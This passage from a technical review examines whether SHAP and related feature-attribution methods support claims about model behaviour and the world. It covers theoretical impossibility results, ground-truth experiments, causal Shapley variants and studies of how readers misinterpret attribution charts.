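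Bilodeau and colleagues also give a result about averages. They draw random models of the form $ax^n - x$, with $a$ from a standard normal distribution, and explain $x = 1$. Under a condition on the background data, the attribution and the slope have opposite signs with a probability between 0.25 and 0.5. (The proof also needs the feature to have mean 0, which the statement omits.)

With $n = 2$ and a background in which $x^2$ averages 0.6, the attribution is $0.4a - 1$ and the slope is $2a - 1$. Their signs differ when $a$ is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens about 30% of the time. When $a = 1$, for example, the attribution is −0.6 but the slope is +1.

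However, someone who knows that the model has this form can work backwards from −0.6 to $a = 1$, and so to the exact slope. For that reader, the attribution determines the model completely, and only the common interpretation of its sign is wrong. How much an attribution reveals therefore depends heavily on what else the reader knows.

They report that the plain gradient, which is neither complete nor dependent on background data, can be used to determine whether the output responds to a feature in a small enough neighbourhood. As printed, this result fixes one neighbourhood for a whole class of models. No single neighbourhood works for all differentiable models, because a model can be flat at $x$ and steep right beside it, so the result needs a limit on how quickly the gradient can change.

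In one of the theorem's motivating cases, researchers studying cancer trials took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on a measure of patient survival. The theorem doesn't strictly apply, because its proof needs a feature with a range of values, and a trial either uses a criterion or drops it. The researchers' conclusion is still unsafe, because effects that cancel out can produce a Shapley value of zero.

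### Does training rescue the attributions?

The best objection to the theorem is that deployed models aren't arbitrary members of a rich class. Training data and learning algorithms favour some models over others, which might link a model's behaviour near an input to its attributions. Bilodeau and colleagues concede that their theory doesn't rule this out, so they ran experiments.

The experiments used five tabular datasets (wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes, protein location in *E. coli* and the age of abalone) and three image datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). Ten neural networks were trained on each dataset from different random seeds. The classifiers' average test accuracy was between 80% and 100%. For 20 test inputs per dataset, one feature at a time was changed by up to 10% of its range in either direction, and the network was run on 20 altered copies.

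From this they knew whether the output is higher on average when the feature goes up than when it goes down, and whether the output varies more than it does in 80% of comparable cases. They tried to predict the first from whether the attribution exceeded a threshold, and the second from whether its absolute value did, using 40 thresholds for each.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over nearby inputs) did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but every method was close to guessing on images. "Close" is a judgement by eye, because the paper plots these results as curves without a summary score for each.

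I think part of SHAP's failure on the first question was built into the test.

In a linear model, a feature with a positive coefficient has a negative SHAP attribution for every input below its mean, although raising the feature always raises the output. If the feature's values lie evenly around the mean, the threshold rule does no better than chance at identifying the direction of this effect. Dividing the attribution by the feature's value minus its mean recovers the coefficient, which gives the correct direction.

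The same flaw probably explains why Integrated Gradients generally did worse when the reference was each feature's mean than when it was the feature's minimum. No input lies below the minimum, so with that reference the attribution has the same sign as the average slope along the path.

The experiments are therefore good evidence against treating a positive SHAP value as a reason to raise the feature, but weaker evidence about what a more careful rule could extract from trained networks.

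Even if real models are simple, their attributions may not reveal how they behave near an input. The models in the table above, for example, have only three straight pieces. To infer a model's behaviour near an input from its attributions, we need an assumption that ties that behaviour to the model's behaviour far away, as monotonicity does.

### Running the model instead

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model to find out. Suppose the output changes by at most $L$ per unit of the feature, and we want to detect whether it ever moves by $\varepsilon$ within a distance $\delta$. We run the model at $n$ random values in that range and report an effect if any output differs from the original. This never gives a false alarm, and according to their formula it detects a real effect with probability

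$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, each run has a 40% chance of finding the effect, so five runs find it 92% of the time. If the effect peaks at the end of the range, half of the detectable region lies outside the range, and a similar detection rate takes 11 runs. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that move together. For ten features, the paper estimates that a detection rate above 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs.

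Limiting a model's steepness would not make the attributions informative in the same way, since no model in the table above is steeper than 1.5 per unit. SHAP can also require many model runs. In the tabular experiments, each explanation averaged over 100 background rows and 500 sets of features, which could take up to 50,000 runs, while determining the truth about one feature took 20.

Running the model does require access to it. A rejected loan applicant usually has only the score and the explanation.

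### Explanations that narrow down the possible models

That applicant might still hope the explanation rules out some models. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this idea. It starts with the set of models the recipient considers possible. The output at $x$ eliminates every model that gives a different output there, and the explanation eliminates every model that would have received a different explanation.

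An explanation that only repeats the model's output rules out no more models than the output itself does. Ruling out a few odd models isn't very useful either, so Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative only if the remaining models form a less complex set, as measured by Rademacher complexity.

Rademacher complexity measures how well a set of models can fit pure noise. Draw $n$ random inputs, label each +1 or −1 by flipping a coin, and find the model in the set whose outputs agree best with the labels. The complexity is the average agreement over many such draws:

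$$R_n(\mathcal{F}) = E\left[\sup_{g \in \mathcal{F}} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \sigma_i\, g(X_i)\right],$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the label of input $X_i$ and $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of models. If outputs lie between −1 and 1, a set that can fit any labels has complexity 1. A set with only one model has complexity 0, because a fixed model agrees with coin flips as much as it disagrees. The set of all constant models is in between. With two inputs, it fits perfectly when the labels match and scores 0 when they differ, so its complexity is 0.5.

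An applicant can learn something useful from an explanation of the bank's two-feature model. Suppose the applicant with a score of 0.9 knows that there are four equally common kinds of applicant and that scores lie between 0 and 1. The attributions of 0.20 for income and 0.25 for debt then leave only one unknown. If $c$ is the score for high income and high debt, the score must be $c + 0.1$ for low income and low debt and $0.8 - 2c$ for low income and high debt, and $c$ must be between 0 and 0.4.

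A fall from high to low income would therefore lower this applicant's score by between 0.40 and 0.80 (the true figure is 0.50). From a single explanation, the applicant can infer that the score would fall and roughly by how much. The applicant cannot infer how income affects people with high debt, because a high income could change their score by anything from −0.80 to +0.40. Günther and colleagues prove more generally that SHAP is informative for models that are constant on each cell of a known grid.

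### Why depth matters for decision trees

The situation changes if the model could be a decision tree of any depth and its features vary continuously. Interventional attributions at $x$ depend only on the expected output and on outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with $x$, which a randomly drawn input almost never does.

We can cut a tiny leaf into the original tree around each of the $n$ random inputs and give it the label from its coin flip. We then adjust another small leaf to restore the expected output. The explanation at $x$ stays the same, and the new tree fits the random labels perfectly. Restricting the set to trees with this explanation therefore does not reduce its complexity, so the explanation is uninformative.

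The argument also works for additive models whose components are deep trees. SHAP gives exactly how far each component is above its average at one value of the feature, but a deep tree can output anything at the other values. Explaining a hundred inputs instead of one doesn't change this, because the tree can have tiny leaves that contain none of those inputs.

Limiting the tree's depth makes SHAP informative again. A tree of depth $K$ has at most $2^K$ leaves. If fitting the random labels takes all of them, none are left to restore the expected output, so the explanation rules out some labellings that were possible before.

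This dividing line is less useful than it sounds, because every actual tree has a finite depth, and a limit of 30 allows over a billion leaves. The proof shows that the complexity falls when $n$ is large enough, but the drop could be tiny. Günther and colleagues leave measuring it to future work.

Developers can also make an explanation informative by attesting that it is locally stable, meaning that it changes only slowly within a stated distance of $x$. The 2025 paper proves this for gradients, and the explanation cards later applied the idea to attributions. Suppose the gradient for a feature is 2, and the developer attests that it changes by at most 1 per unit. Raising the feature by 0.5 must then raise the output by between 0.875 and 1.125. Without the attestation, the gradient could be completely different at a point very close to $x$.

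Even an almost linear model can have tiny ripples that tilt its gradient at a point in any direction, which is a weakness of using gradients as attributions. SHAP is more robust to such ripples. If a model's outputs all lie within $\varepsilon$ of a linear model's, each of its interventional SHAP attributions lies within $2\varepsilon$ of the linear model's attribution for the same feature.

### Does an explanation have to reveal the model?

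Günther and colleagues respond to the objection that an explanation of one decision need not help anyone reconstruct the model. They argue that SHAP and similar methods compute their explanations from the model's outputs at other inputs, so the explanations necessarily restrict what the model can do at those inputs. They also want to judge explanation algorithms, which requires looking beyond a single decision.

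That is reasonable, but their measure misses some information. Subtracting the sum of the attributions from the output gives the expected output. Suppose outputs lie between −1 and 1, the explained output is 1, and the attributions sum to 0.02. The expected output is then 0.98, so at most 2% of inputs can have an output of 0 or below. The explanation still counts as uninformative for deep trees, because a deep tree can have any finite number of exceptions in tiny leaves.

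If the attributions in this example sum to 0, the expected output is 1, so the model must return 1 almost everywhere. That explanation determines the model almost completely, an exception to the paper's claim that SHAP is uninformative for every tree in the class.

Günther and colleagues conclude that, without an assurance of simplicity or stability, one cannot deduce anything tangible from such explanations. This is too strong, because attributions still support claims about how much each feature contributed to an output. But the proof shows that, if the model could be any deep tree, one applicant's attributions put essentially no limit on the score of any particular applicant with a different income and debt. This matters because someone contesting a decision often needs to know how the model would have treated a slightly different application. Günther and colleagues therefore doubt that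 current local explanations are adequate under the EU's AI Act.

### Features that are irrelevant to a prediction

Huang, Marques-Silva and their co-authors make a different criticism, which applies even if we know the whole model. They argue that SHAP can give a large attribution to a feature that has no bearing on a prediction, and zero to the feature that decides it. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) blames the value function for this and keeps the Shapley formula. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) restates the criticism and reviews the group's replacement for SHAP.

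The definition of relevance in these proofs comes from logic. A set of features is sufficient for a prediction if fixing those features at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed from it. Otherwise it is irrelevant.

Their smallest example has two binary features, with all four inputs equally common:

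| | $x_2 = 0$ | $x_2 = 1$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $x_1 = 0$ | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| $x_1 = 1$ | 1 | 1 |

At the input (1, 1), the output is 1. Fixing $x_1 = 1$ guarantees this output, and fixing $x_2 = 1$ does not, so only $x_1$ is relevant. The expected output is 0.75. It becomes 1 if we know only $x_1$ and 1.25 if we know only $x_2$, which gives the attributions

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\bigl[(1 - 0.75) + (1 - 1.25)\bigr] = 0, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12\bigl[(1.25 - 0.75) + (1 - 1)\bigr] = 0.25.$$

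The relevant feature gets zero attribution, and the irrelevant one gets the whole gap. Because the features are independent, the interventional and conditional value functions agree, so switching between them would not change this result.

This also happens with continuous features. Létoffé and colleagues give an example in which the features are spread evenly between −0.5 and 1.5. If $x_1$ is at least 0.5, the output is $x_1$. Otherwise it is $x_2 + 1$ when $x_2$ is at least 0.5, and $x_2 - 2$ when it is lower. At (1, 1), raising $x_1$ by 0.1 raises the output by 0.1, and changing $x_2$ has no effect. Yet the attributions are 0 for $x_1$ and +0.5 for $x_2$. Létoffé and colleagues also give a continuous model, with a limit on its steepness, that has the same attributions.

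### A share of a gap is not logical relevance

Defenders of SHAP can answer that it divides the gap between an output and the average output among the features, rather than measuring whether each feature is relevant. In the table above, $x_2$ accounts for the gap of 0.25 because learning that $x_2 = 1$ raises the expected output when $x_1$ is unknown. The contribution claim is correct, and so is the use claim, since the output depends on $x_2$ when $x_1 = 0$. In the 2026 paper, scores are "misleading" whenever an irrelevant feature gets a nonzero score or a relevant one gets zero. By that definition, any method that divides the gap from an average will be misleading for some models.

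I find this answer convincing as a defence of the numbers, but not of how people have described them.

Létoffé and colleagues note that earlier work interpreted a score of zero as no contribution to the prediction. A doctor told that a feature made no contribution is unlikely to suspect that the feature alone guarantees the prediction.

The proposed replacement, corrected SHAP scores, uses a value function that is 1 if the known features are sufficient for the prediction and 0 otherwise. In the two-feature table, $x_1$ gets a score of 1 and $x_2$ gets 0. A feature gets zero exactly when it is irrelevant, and the scores also work when predictions are categories instead of numbers.

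A corrected score of zero supports the claim that changing this feature alone would leave this prediction unchanged, whereas an ordinary attribution of zero does not. But the corrected scores sum to 1 rather than to the gap between the output and the expected output, so they cannot show how much each feature contributed to that gap. They are also never negative, so they do not show whether a feature raised or lowered the output.

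The 2026 paper compares the two kinds of score on ten tabular datasets and MNIST, with 50 test inputs for each table and 20 for MNIST. It measures how much the two rankings of the top five features overlap, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. When features were ranked by signed SHAP score, the average overlap was 0.84 on the iris dataset, 0.37 on a dataset of adult incomes and 0.0 on MNIST. Létoffé and colleagues describe this as essentially no correlation, which is too strong because iris and two other datasets had averages above 0.5.

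Low overlap would not show which ranking is better, because the two scores measure different things. The software also checks sufficiency only on a sample of inputs, so an insufficient set of features can pass if the sample contains no counterexample.

Létoffé and colleagues want researchers to reassess the most significant conclusions in publications that rely on SHAP. That seems right for conclusions about which features a prediction depends on, but a study that reports only how much each feature contributes to the difference between a prediction and a baseline needs no correction for this reason.

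Relevance is also harder to define when the output is a number, because someone has to decide how large a change must be to count. For the bank's applicant with a score of 0.9, if changes of up to 0.45 don't count, both features are relevant and each gets a corrected score of 0.5. If changes of up to 0.55 don't count, low debt is sufficient by itself, so debt gets 1 and income gets 0, even though a low income would lower the applicant's score by 0.50.

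## Experiments in which the right answer is known

The proofs don't show how often attributions mislead people about the models and data they work with. To measure that, researchers need cases where they can learn the right answer without relying on the attributions. Bilodeau and colleagues found it by running networks on altered inputs. Others have used known physical equations, common knowledge about a market, or data they altered or generated themselves.

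### A chaotic system with known equations

Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, trained a small neural network to imitate the Lorenz-63 system, a standard example of chaos in weather research. Three numbers describe its state, and they change according to

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 10(y - x), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = x(28 - z) - y, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = xy - \tfrac{8}{3}z.$$

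The state circles within one of two lobes and occasionally crosses to the other. The network predicts the state 0.25 time units ahead from the current state. It explained 99.99% of the variance on held-out data.

The first equation shows the difference between a sensitivity, which is the effect of a small change, and an attribution. Raising $y$ by 1 always adds 10 to the rate of change of $x$, so the sensitivity is +10 everywhere. An attribution also depends on how far $y$ is from its reference value. Over a long run $x$ and $y$ both average zero, so when $y$ is −5, its attribution relative to the mean state is 10 × (−5) = −50. Both numbers are correct, but only the sensitivity supports a direction claim.

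Higgs and colleagues calculated three physical references from the equations alone. One is the exact derivative of the future state with respect to the current one. Another multiplies that derivative by the current state, and the last accumulates it along a straight line from the mean state, as Integrated Gradients does. They then compared these references with the results of seven explanation methods at 500 states:

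| Measure | Method and reference of the same kind | Method and reference of different kinds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of signs that agree | 0.90–1.00 | 0.65–0.76 |
| Correlation of magnitudes | 0.86–0.99 | 0.19–0.33 |

The correlations in the middle column exclude one method that passes on only positive contributions. Signed gradients had a correlation of roughly zero (−0.08 to 0.02) with attributions that multiply the gradient by the input, so those attributions were almost useless for predicting the effect of small changes.

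High scores in the middle column show that this network learned derivatives close to the true ones, at least on the whole. They do not show that a method is useful, because each reference is computed with much the same formula as the methods it matches.

Inside the lobes, where small disturbances barely grow, the network's forecasts were more accurate, but six of the seven methods agreed less with their matching references. The network must be responsible for much of this disagreement, because a gradient method computes the network's derivative exactly, and any difference from the true derivative is therefore the network's error. Higgs and colleagues suggest that many wrong sensitivities can still give good forecasts in the lobes because errors grow slowly there. Even a nearly perfect forecast score is therefore poor evidence that a network's attributions describe the system it imitates.

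The study covers one network with three inputs, and its Shapley values use the mean state as a single reference input. It does not test attributions against the expected output. Few real systems have known exact equations.

### House prices

Xu, Chau and Burden (2025), in *From Abstract to Actionable*, used common knowledge about houses, a weaker standard than equations. A larger or better-built house should cost more, and one with more traffic noise should cost less. They trained a random forest on sales in King County, Washington, from January 2020 to October 2023. Its median error was 10.6% for homes sold in December 2023.

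Pairwise Shapley explains a home's predicted price by comparing the home with one other, much as estate agents do when they value homes. In one example, the method attributed −\$27,000 of the gap in predicted price to the home having 430 fewer square feet than a comparable one, and +\$38,000 to its lower traffic noise.

To compare this with other methods, Xu and colleagues converted attributions for living area into dollars per square foot. For the usual methods, they took 500 random pairs of homes and divided the difference between the two homes' attributions by the difference in area. For their own method, they divided the pairwise attribution by the difference in area.

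| Method | Mean, dollars per square foot | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interventional, 100 sampled rows | 172 | 239 |
| Interventional, 10 cluster centres | 260 | 270 |
| Conditional | 234 | 244 |
| Path-dependent TreeSHAP | 158 | 235 |
| Pairwise, comparable home | 189 | 139 |
| Pairwise, random home | 191 | 135 |

Every row of the table uses the same model. Replacing sampled data points with cluster centres raised the mean by half, even though both methods estimate the same quantity. Some of the variation may be sampling error, since the software used only 100 data points for several of the methods.

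The main test was how often the attributions moved in the expected direction. Those from the pairwise methods did so most often for all three features Xu and colleagues checked (living area, building grade and traffic noise).

A simple model shows how the usual methods can fail this test. Suppose the predicted price is the area times a local price per square foot, and the two are independent in the background data, with averages of 2,000 square feet and \$300. The formula for products given earlier makes the attribution of area

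$$\phi_{\text{area}} = \tfrac12(\text{area} - 2000)(\text{local price} + 300).$$

A 1,000-square-foot home where space costs \$100 per square foot gets an attribution of −\$200,000 for area, and a 1,200-square-foot home where space costs \$500 per square foot gets −\$320,000. The larger home has the lower attribution, although the model's price always rises with area. Dividing the change in attribution by the 200-square-foot difference gives −\$600 per square foot. As in the heart-disease plots, comparing attributions across different cases mixes in the effects of other features. A direct pairwise comparison of the same homes attributes +\$60,000 to area.

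The pairwise method also had two built-in advantages. First, when two homes had the same value of a feature, the test counted an attribution of zero as correct, and a comparison with a single reference always gives that feature zero. Second, if the model is monotonic in a feature, a pairwise attribution can never have the wrong sign.

A wrong sign from the pairwise method therefore comes from the model, while a wrong sign from the other methods could also come from the subtraction. The expected directions describe the housing market, so a model could differ from them and its attributions could still describe it accurately.

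In a second test, Xu and colleagues changed only the living area of 500 homes, by up to 250 square feet in either direction in steps of 50. The right answer was the resulting change in the forest's predicted price. The pairwise attribution matched it exactly, as it must when only one feature differs. The change in the living area attribution did not match it under the interventional or conditional method, and the conditional method was further off because it spread the change over several features. The pairwise method therefore supports a change claim here, but only because its attribution is the difference between two model outputs.

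### Watermarks on cats and dogs

Attributions are often used to detect when a model relies on a shortcut. In a well-known case, researchers applied an attribution method to a classifier of horse pictures. The method highlighted a photographer's watermark, and the researchers concluded that the classifier relied on it. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether such highlighting depends on what a network has learned.

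They took 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs and made three training sets. In the confounded set, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the balanced set, it appeared on half of each, so it carried no information about the animal. The last set had no watermarks. The networks' accuracy shows what they learned (the scores are the probability that a random dog gets a higher "dog" score than a random cat):

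| Trained on | Tested on confounded images | Tested on balanced images | Tested on images without watermarks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confounded images | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced images | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Images without watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks in the first row clearly used the watermark as a clue, because they did much worse once it stopped going with dogs.

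Clark and colleagues then divided the average size of the attributions in the watermarked area by the average over the whole image. The ratio was about 2 when the test image had a watermark and about 1 when it did not, whichever set the network had been trained on. For Gradient SHAP, which estimates SHAP values from a network's gradients, the presence of a watermark explained 68% of the variation in this ratio across the confounded and balanced networks. The choice between those two training sets explained 2%. The other four methods gave similar figures. A plain edge-detection filter, which does not use the network, also highlighted the watermarks.

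In a second experiment, Clark and colleagues changed the lightness of whole photographs of animals and vehicles. Four of the five methods gave larger attributions to lightness when the test images were brighter, whether or not lightness had been a clue during training. They conclude that attributions reflect how much a feature stands out in the image (its salience) far more than how informative it is.

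This is strong evidence against treating a highlighted watermark as proof of a shortcut, but weaker evidence that the attributions are wrong about the networks. The experiment controls whether the watermark is informative in the data, but a network's output can depend on an uninformative mark. The networks in the last row of the table were trained on images without watermarks, yet their scores fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half the test images had one. Large attributions to the mark could therefore correctly support a use claim.

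The reference image may also explain part of the result. When Clark and colleagues reversed the colour encoding without changing the picture, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels, Gradient SHAP gave the watermarked area less attribution than before instead of more. Attributions tend to grow with the distance between a pixel and its reference value, and a reference of zero means black in one encoding and white in the other. If the software used zeros, a common default, some of the "salience" is distance from the reference.

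The measure also discards the sign of each attribution. In the confounded networks, the watermark should push the output towards "dog", so signed attributions might separate the networks better. Clark and colleagues used one type of network and default settings, and they did not control how informative the animals themselves were. An analyst who suspects a shortcut can check for it as they did, by running the network on images with and without the watermark.

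### A simulation of customer retention

So far the known answers have mostly concerned models. To test a world claim, we need to know what causes the outcome itself, and a simulation is the easiest place to know it. Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, present one in SHAP's own documentation. (Lundberg is one of the authors.)

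Their code generates 10,000 customers of a subscription service and decides at random whether each one renews, with a probability that depends on known causes. They then trained an ensemble of decision trees to predict renewal from eight features. The three with the largest attributions on average were the discount offered, advertising spend and the number of bugs the customer reported. All three are misleading as guides to action:

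| Feature | Pattern in the attributions | True effect on renewal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bugs reported | More reports, more renewals | None from reporting, slightly negative from encountering bugs |
| Discount | Larger discounts, fewer renewals | Slightly positive |
| Advertising spend | More spending, more renewals | None |
| Regional economy | Better economy, more renewals | Positive |

How much a customer needs the product and how many bugs they encountered explain the first two rows, but neither is an input to the model. Customers who need the product use it more, encounter and report more bugs, and renew more often. The sales team gives its largest discounts to customers who seem to need the product least.

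Under the simulation's formulas, customers with a need of +1 get an average discount of 19%, and those with a need of −1 get 31%, on a scale where most customers fall between −2 and 2. The higher need raises the log-odds of renewal by 2.52, while the larger discount raises them by only 0.04. A model given the discount but not the need will therefore predict a lower chance of renewal for customers with large discounts, which is correct as a prediction.

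The error about advertising has a different source, because the data contain everything that influences advertising spend. The company spends more on heavy users and on customers whose product had a recent upgrade, and both groups renew more often. Advertising spend therefore combines information about two real causes of renewal. The training algorithm favours simple models, so the model relied partly on advertising spend instead of on the causes themselves. Dillon and colleagues warn that this error is harder to notice than the one about bugs, because people expect advertising to work.

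Better attributions would not solve any of this. The trained model does predict more renewals when advertising spend is higher, so an accurate explanation of the model has to show that.

Dillon and colleagues recovered the right answer for advertising with double machine learning. This method trains one model to predict advertising spend from its possible causes and another to predict renewal from the same variables, then tests whether the two models' errors are correlated. If advertising worked, customers who saw more of it than predicted would renew more often than predicted. The test found no evidence of an effect (p = 0.85). A high p-value doesn't prove that the effect is zero, but here we know from the code that it is. The same adjustment can't remove the influence of product need on discounts, because the data don't include product need.

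The attribution to the economy can be read causally because the simulation draws that feature independently of everything else that affects renewal. Dillon and colleagues require the feature to be independent of the other features in the model and of unmeasured causes of the outcome. The data can provide evidence about the first condition, but judging the second requires knowing how the data were generated.

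The first condition matters even for a feature that the company sets at random. In the simulation, the number of sales calls is random, and each call directly adds 0.035 to the log-odds of renewal. But calls also lead to other interactions with the customer and increase the need for the product, so one extra call adds about 0.27 in total. Interactions are a separate feature in the model, and their attribution can include much of this effect. The attribution for sales calls could then greatly understate the effect of another call.

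### A common effect

Hidden common causes are one source of misleading attributions. It might seem that the cure is to measure everything and put it all in the model, but *cc-Shapley* shows how that can backfire. In its main example, a doctor measures a patient's blood glucose $G$ to test for diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast. Glucose depends on the carbohydrates eaten, $C$, on diabetes, $Y$ (1 if present, 0 if not), and on random noise, $U$:

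$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U.$$

Fifteen percent of patients have diabetes, regardless of how much they ate for breakfast. But once we know a patient's glucose level, breakfast helps predict diabetes. At a glucose level of 130, the probability of diabetes falls from 0.99 if the patient ate 20 units of carbohydrate to 0.21 at 60 units and below 0.001 at 100, because a large breakfast accounts for the high reading.

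Take the patient with a glucose level of 130 who ate 100 units. The probability of diabetes is 0.15 if we know nothing or only the breakfast, 0.18 if we know only the glucose, and 0.00 if we know both. The conditional attributions are

$$\phi_C = \tfrac12\bigl[(0.15 - 0.15) + (0.00 - 0.18)\bigr] = -0.09, \qquad \phi_G = \tfrac12\bigl[(0.18 - 0.15) + (0.00 - 0.15)\bigr] = -0.06.$$

The −0.09 is right as a contribution claim, because learning about the breakfast should make the doctor less worried. As a world claim, it would mean that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

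*cc-Shapley* addresses this by treating the already known features as if someone had set them, rather than as observations. If someone forced the glucose level to 130, for instance with an infusion, we could infer nothing from it about diabetes or breakfast. The probability of diabetes would stay at 0.15, and learning what the person ate for breakfast wouldn't change it, so carbohydrates get an attribution of zero. The attribution of glucose stays at −0.06 because nothing else in the example influences breakfast, which makes setting breakfast equivalent to observing it.

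The two attributions now sum to −0.06, although the gap to explain is −0.15. The correction removes additivity, so a cc-Shapley value can't support the claim that a feature accounts for a share of the gap.

In a second simulation, the problem affects a real cause. A higher body mass index (BMI) raises the risk of diabetes, and both influence glucose and average blood sugar. Ordinary Shapley values get the direction of BMI's effect wrong, so a reader could conclude that a high BMI protects against diabetes, while cc-Shapley values get it right. Both simulations are small and hand-made, and the method took their causal structure as given, so they show that the correction works when its assumptions hold.

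The paper also applies the method to measurements of eight proteins, using a causal graph from earlier research. The ordinary and corrected values differed noticeably for two of the proteins. The corrected values were closer to each protein's individual association with the target, as they should be if the graph is right. But the true attributions for these proteins are unknown.

### What a world claim needs

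The retention case goes wrong because the model leaves out a common cause, and the breakfast case goes wrong because it includes a common effect. Running the model can't reveal which problem is present, so a claim about the world needs one of two other kinds of support.

The most direct way to estimate a feature's effect on the outcome is an experiment. If the company gave discounts at random, customers with large and small discounts would have the same average need for the product, and a difference in renewals would be due to the discount. Without an experiment, the analyst needs a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects, and data that include the common causes of the feature and the outcome. The graph also shows which variables to leave out of the adjustment, including effects of the outcome, such as glucose in the diabetes example.

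Support for a causal graph has to come mostly from knowledge of the subject. Algorithms can sometimes recover a graph from data, and *cc-Shapley* successfully used such an algorithm on simulated data with linear relationships and noise that was not normally distributed. The algorithm relies on both conditions and on the absence of hidden common causes.

### Causal variants of Shapley values

Several researchers have built causal assumptions into the Shapley value, and *cc-Shapley* compares what their methods divide among the features. Do-Shapley, by Jung and colleagues, sets the known features by intervention and averages the real outcome. Causal Shapley values, by Heskes and colleagues, also set the known features by intervention but average the model's output. Asymmetric Shapley values, by Frye and colleagues, keep the usual conditional value function but average only over orders in which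 causes come before their effects.

For the patient with a glucose level of 130 and 100 units of carbohydrate, and a model that predicts as well as possible, the example's formulas give:

| Method | Glucose | Carbohydrates | What it assumes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conditional Shapley | −0.06 | −0.09 | No causal knowledge |
| cc-Shapley | −0.06 | 0 | Known graph, no hidden common causes |
| Asymmetric Shapley | −0.15 | 0 | Known causal order of the features |
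| Causal Shapley | +0.04 | −0.19 | Known causal relations among the features |
| Do-Shapley | 0 | 0 | Known graph, outcome not a cause of the features |

Causal Shapley values assign carbohydrates an even larger negative number than the conditional method does. The arithmetic is correct because the method divides the model's output among the features, and that output falls when someone enters a larger breakfast. "Causal" refers to how features influence one another and the model's output, so the result still doesn't support a claim about diabetes.

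Do-Shapley gives both features zero because, in this example, neither eating breakfast nor changing the glucose level affects whether the patient has diabetes. Zero is the right answer for someone deciding how to prevent the disease, but it is useless to a doctor looking for signs of it. The method is meant for outcomes that come after all the features, as renewal does in the retention case. Another variant by Janzing and colleagues, called intrinsic causal contribution, credits each feature only with the variation it doesn't inherit from its own causes. It also gives both features zero here.

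Asymmetric Shapley values do well in this example and still add up to the gap of −0.15. However, *cc-Shapley* points out an inconsistency. If a feature affects the outcome only through an intermediate variable that is also in the model, the feature gets credit because it comes before that variable in the causal order. If the outcome instead affects the feature through the intermediate variable, the feature comes last and gets no credit, although it may be just as informative.

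Even a correct cc-Shapley value does not measure the effect of intervening on a feature. The method intervenes on the other features but only observes the one being scored, so glucose keeps a nonzero value although it doesn't cause diabetes. For the same reason, bug reports in the retention case would keep a positive value even if the company had measured product need. Someone deciding whether to offer larger discounts can estimate the effect of the discount directly, without dividing the prediction among features. The existing retention data would not be enough for this without an experiment or a measurement of product need.

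## How people read and report attributions

Many people misread attributions in the ways described so far, according to experiments with readers and a survey of published papers. Few studies, however, measure exactly which conclusions people draw from SHAP values.

### What readers conclude from a chart

Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested whether lay readers notice what cannot be inferred from an explanation. They recruited 200 people in the UK through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant saw four kinds of explanation of a model that predicts a high or low risk of chronic disease from features such as glucose and body mass index. One was a bar chart of each feature's overall importance to the model. For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer.

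One statement about the bar chart was that the model uses all seven features and that glucose matters most. Readers could check this against the chart. Another was that raising a person's BMI and insulin would raise their predicted risk of diabetes. The correct answer was "cannot infer", because the statement is about direction and the bars had no signs.

With all four kinds of explanation, participants did better on statements they could judge from the explanation than on those they couldn't. They understood the importance chart better than most of the other explanations, but were also more likely to draw unsupported conclusions from it. Those who did so tended to be overconfident, while those who saw that the explanation didn't contain the answer were less sure.

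Prior knowledge may account for some of the errors. Many people have heard that a high BMI raises the risk of diabetes, so a participant could call that statement true without inferring it from the chart. The charts also showed the overall importance of features in simple models, not SHAP values for one output. SHAP charts have signed bars, which seem to show whether increasing a feature raises or lowers the output, so the error could be more common with SHAP, but this experiment didn't test that.

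Xuan and colleagues also cite an experiment by Chromik and colleagues in which readers drew conclusions about the whole model from additive explanations of single outputs. A reader of the bank's explanation would make this mistake by assuming that a high income always accounts for +0.20, when it accounts for +0.10 for applicants with high debt.

Technical training doesn't seem to prevent such errors. *Summarize with Caution* (Okeson, Caruana and colleagues, 2021) reports a 2020 finding by Kaur and colleagues that even experienced machine-learning developers misuse interpretability tools and trust them too much. Okeson and colleagues also interviewed ten developers, nine of whom had used SHAP. All ten ranked features by the average size of their attributions, ignoring sign, and used the rankings to check that a model was reasonable or to describe it to others.

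Such a ranking can't support a direction claim, because it discards the signs. If the attributions are interventional, a nonzero average does support a use claim. But the order of the features depends on how much they vary as well as on how strongly the output responds to them. In a linear model, the average size is

$$E|\phi_i| = |b_i|\,E\bigl|X_i - E[X_i]\bigr|.$$

A feature with a coefficient of 1 whose values are typically 10 units from their mean has an average absolute attribution of 10. A feature with a coefficient of 5 whose values are typically 1 unit from their mean has an average of only 5, although raising it by one unit changes the output five times as much.

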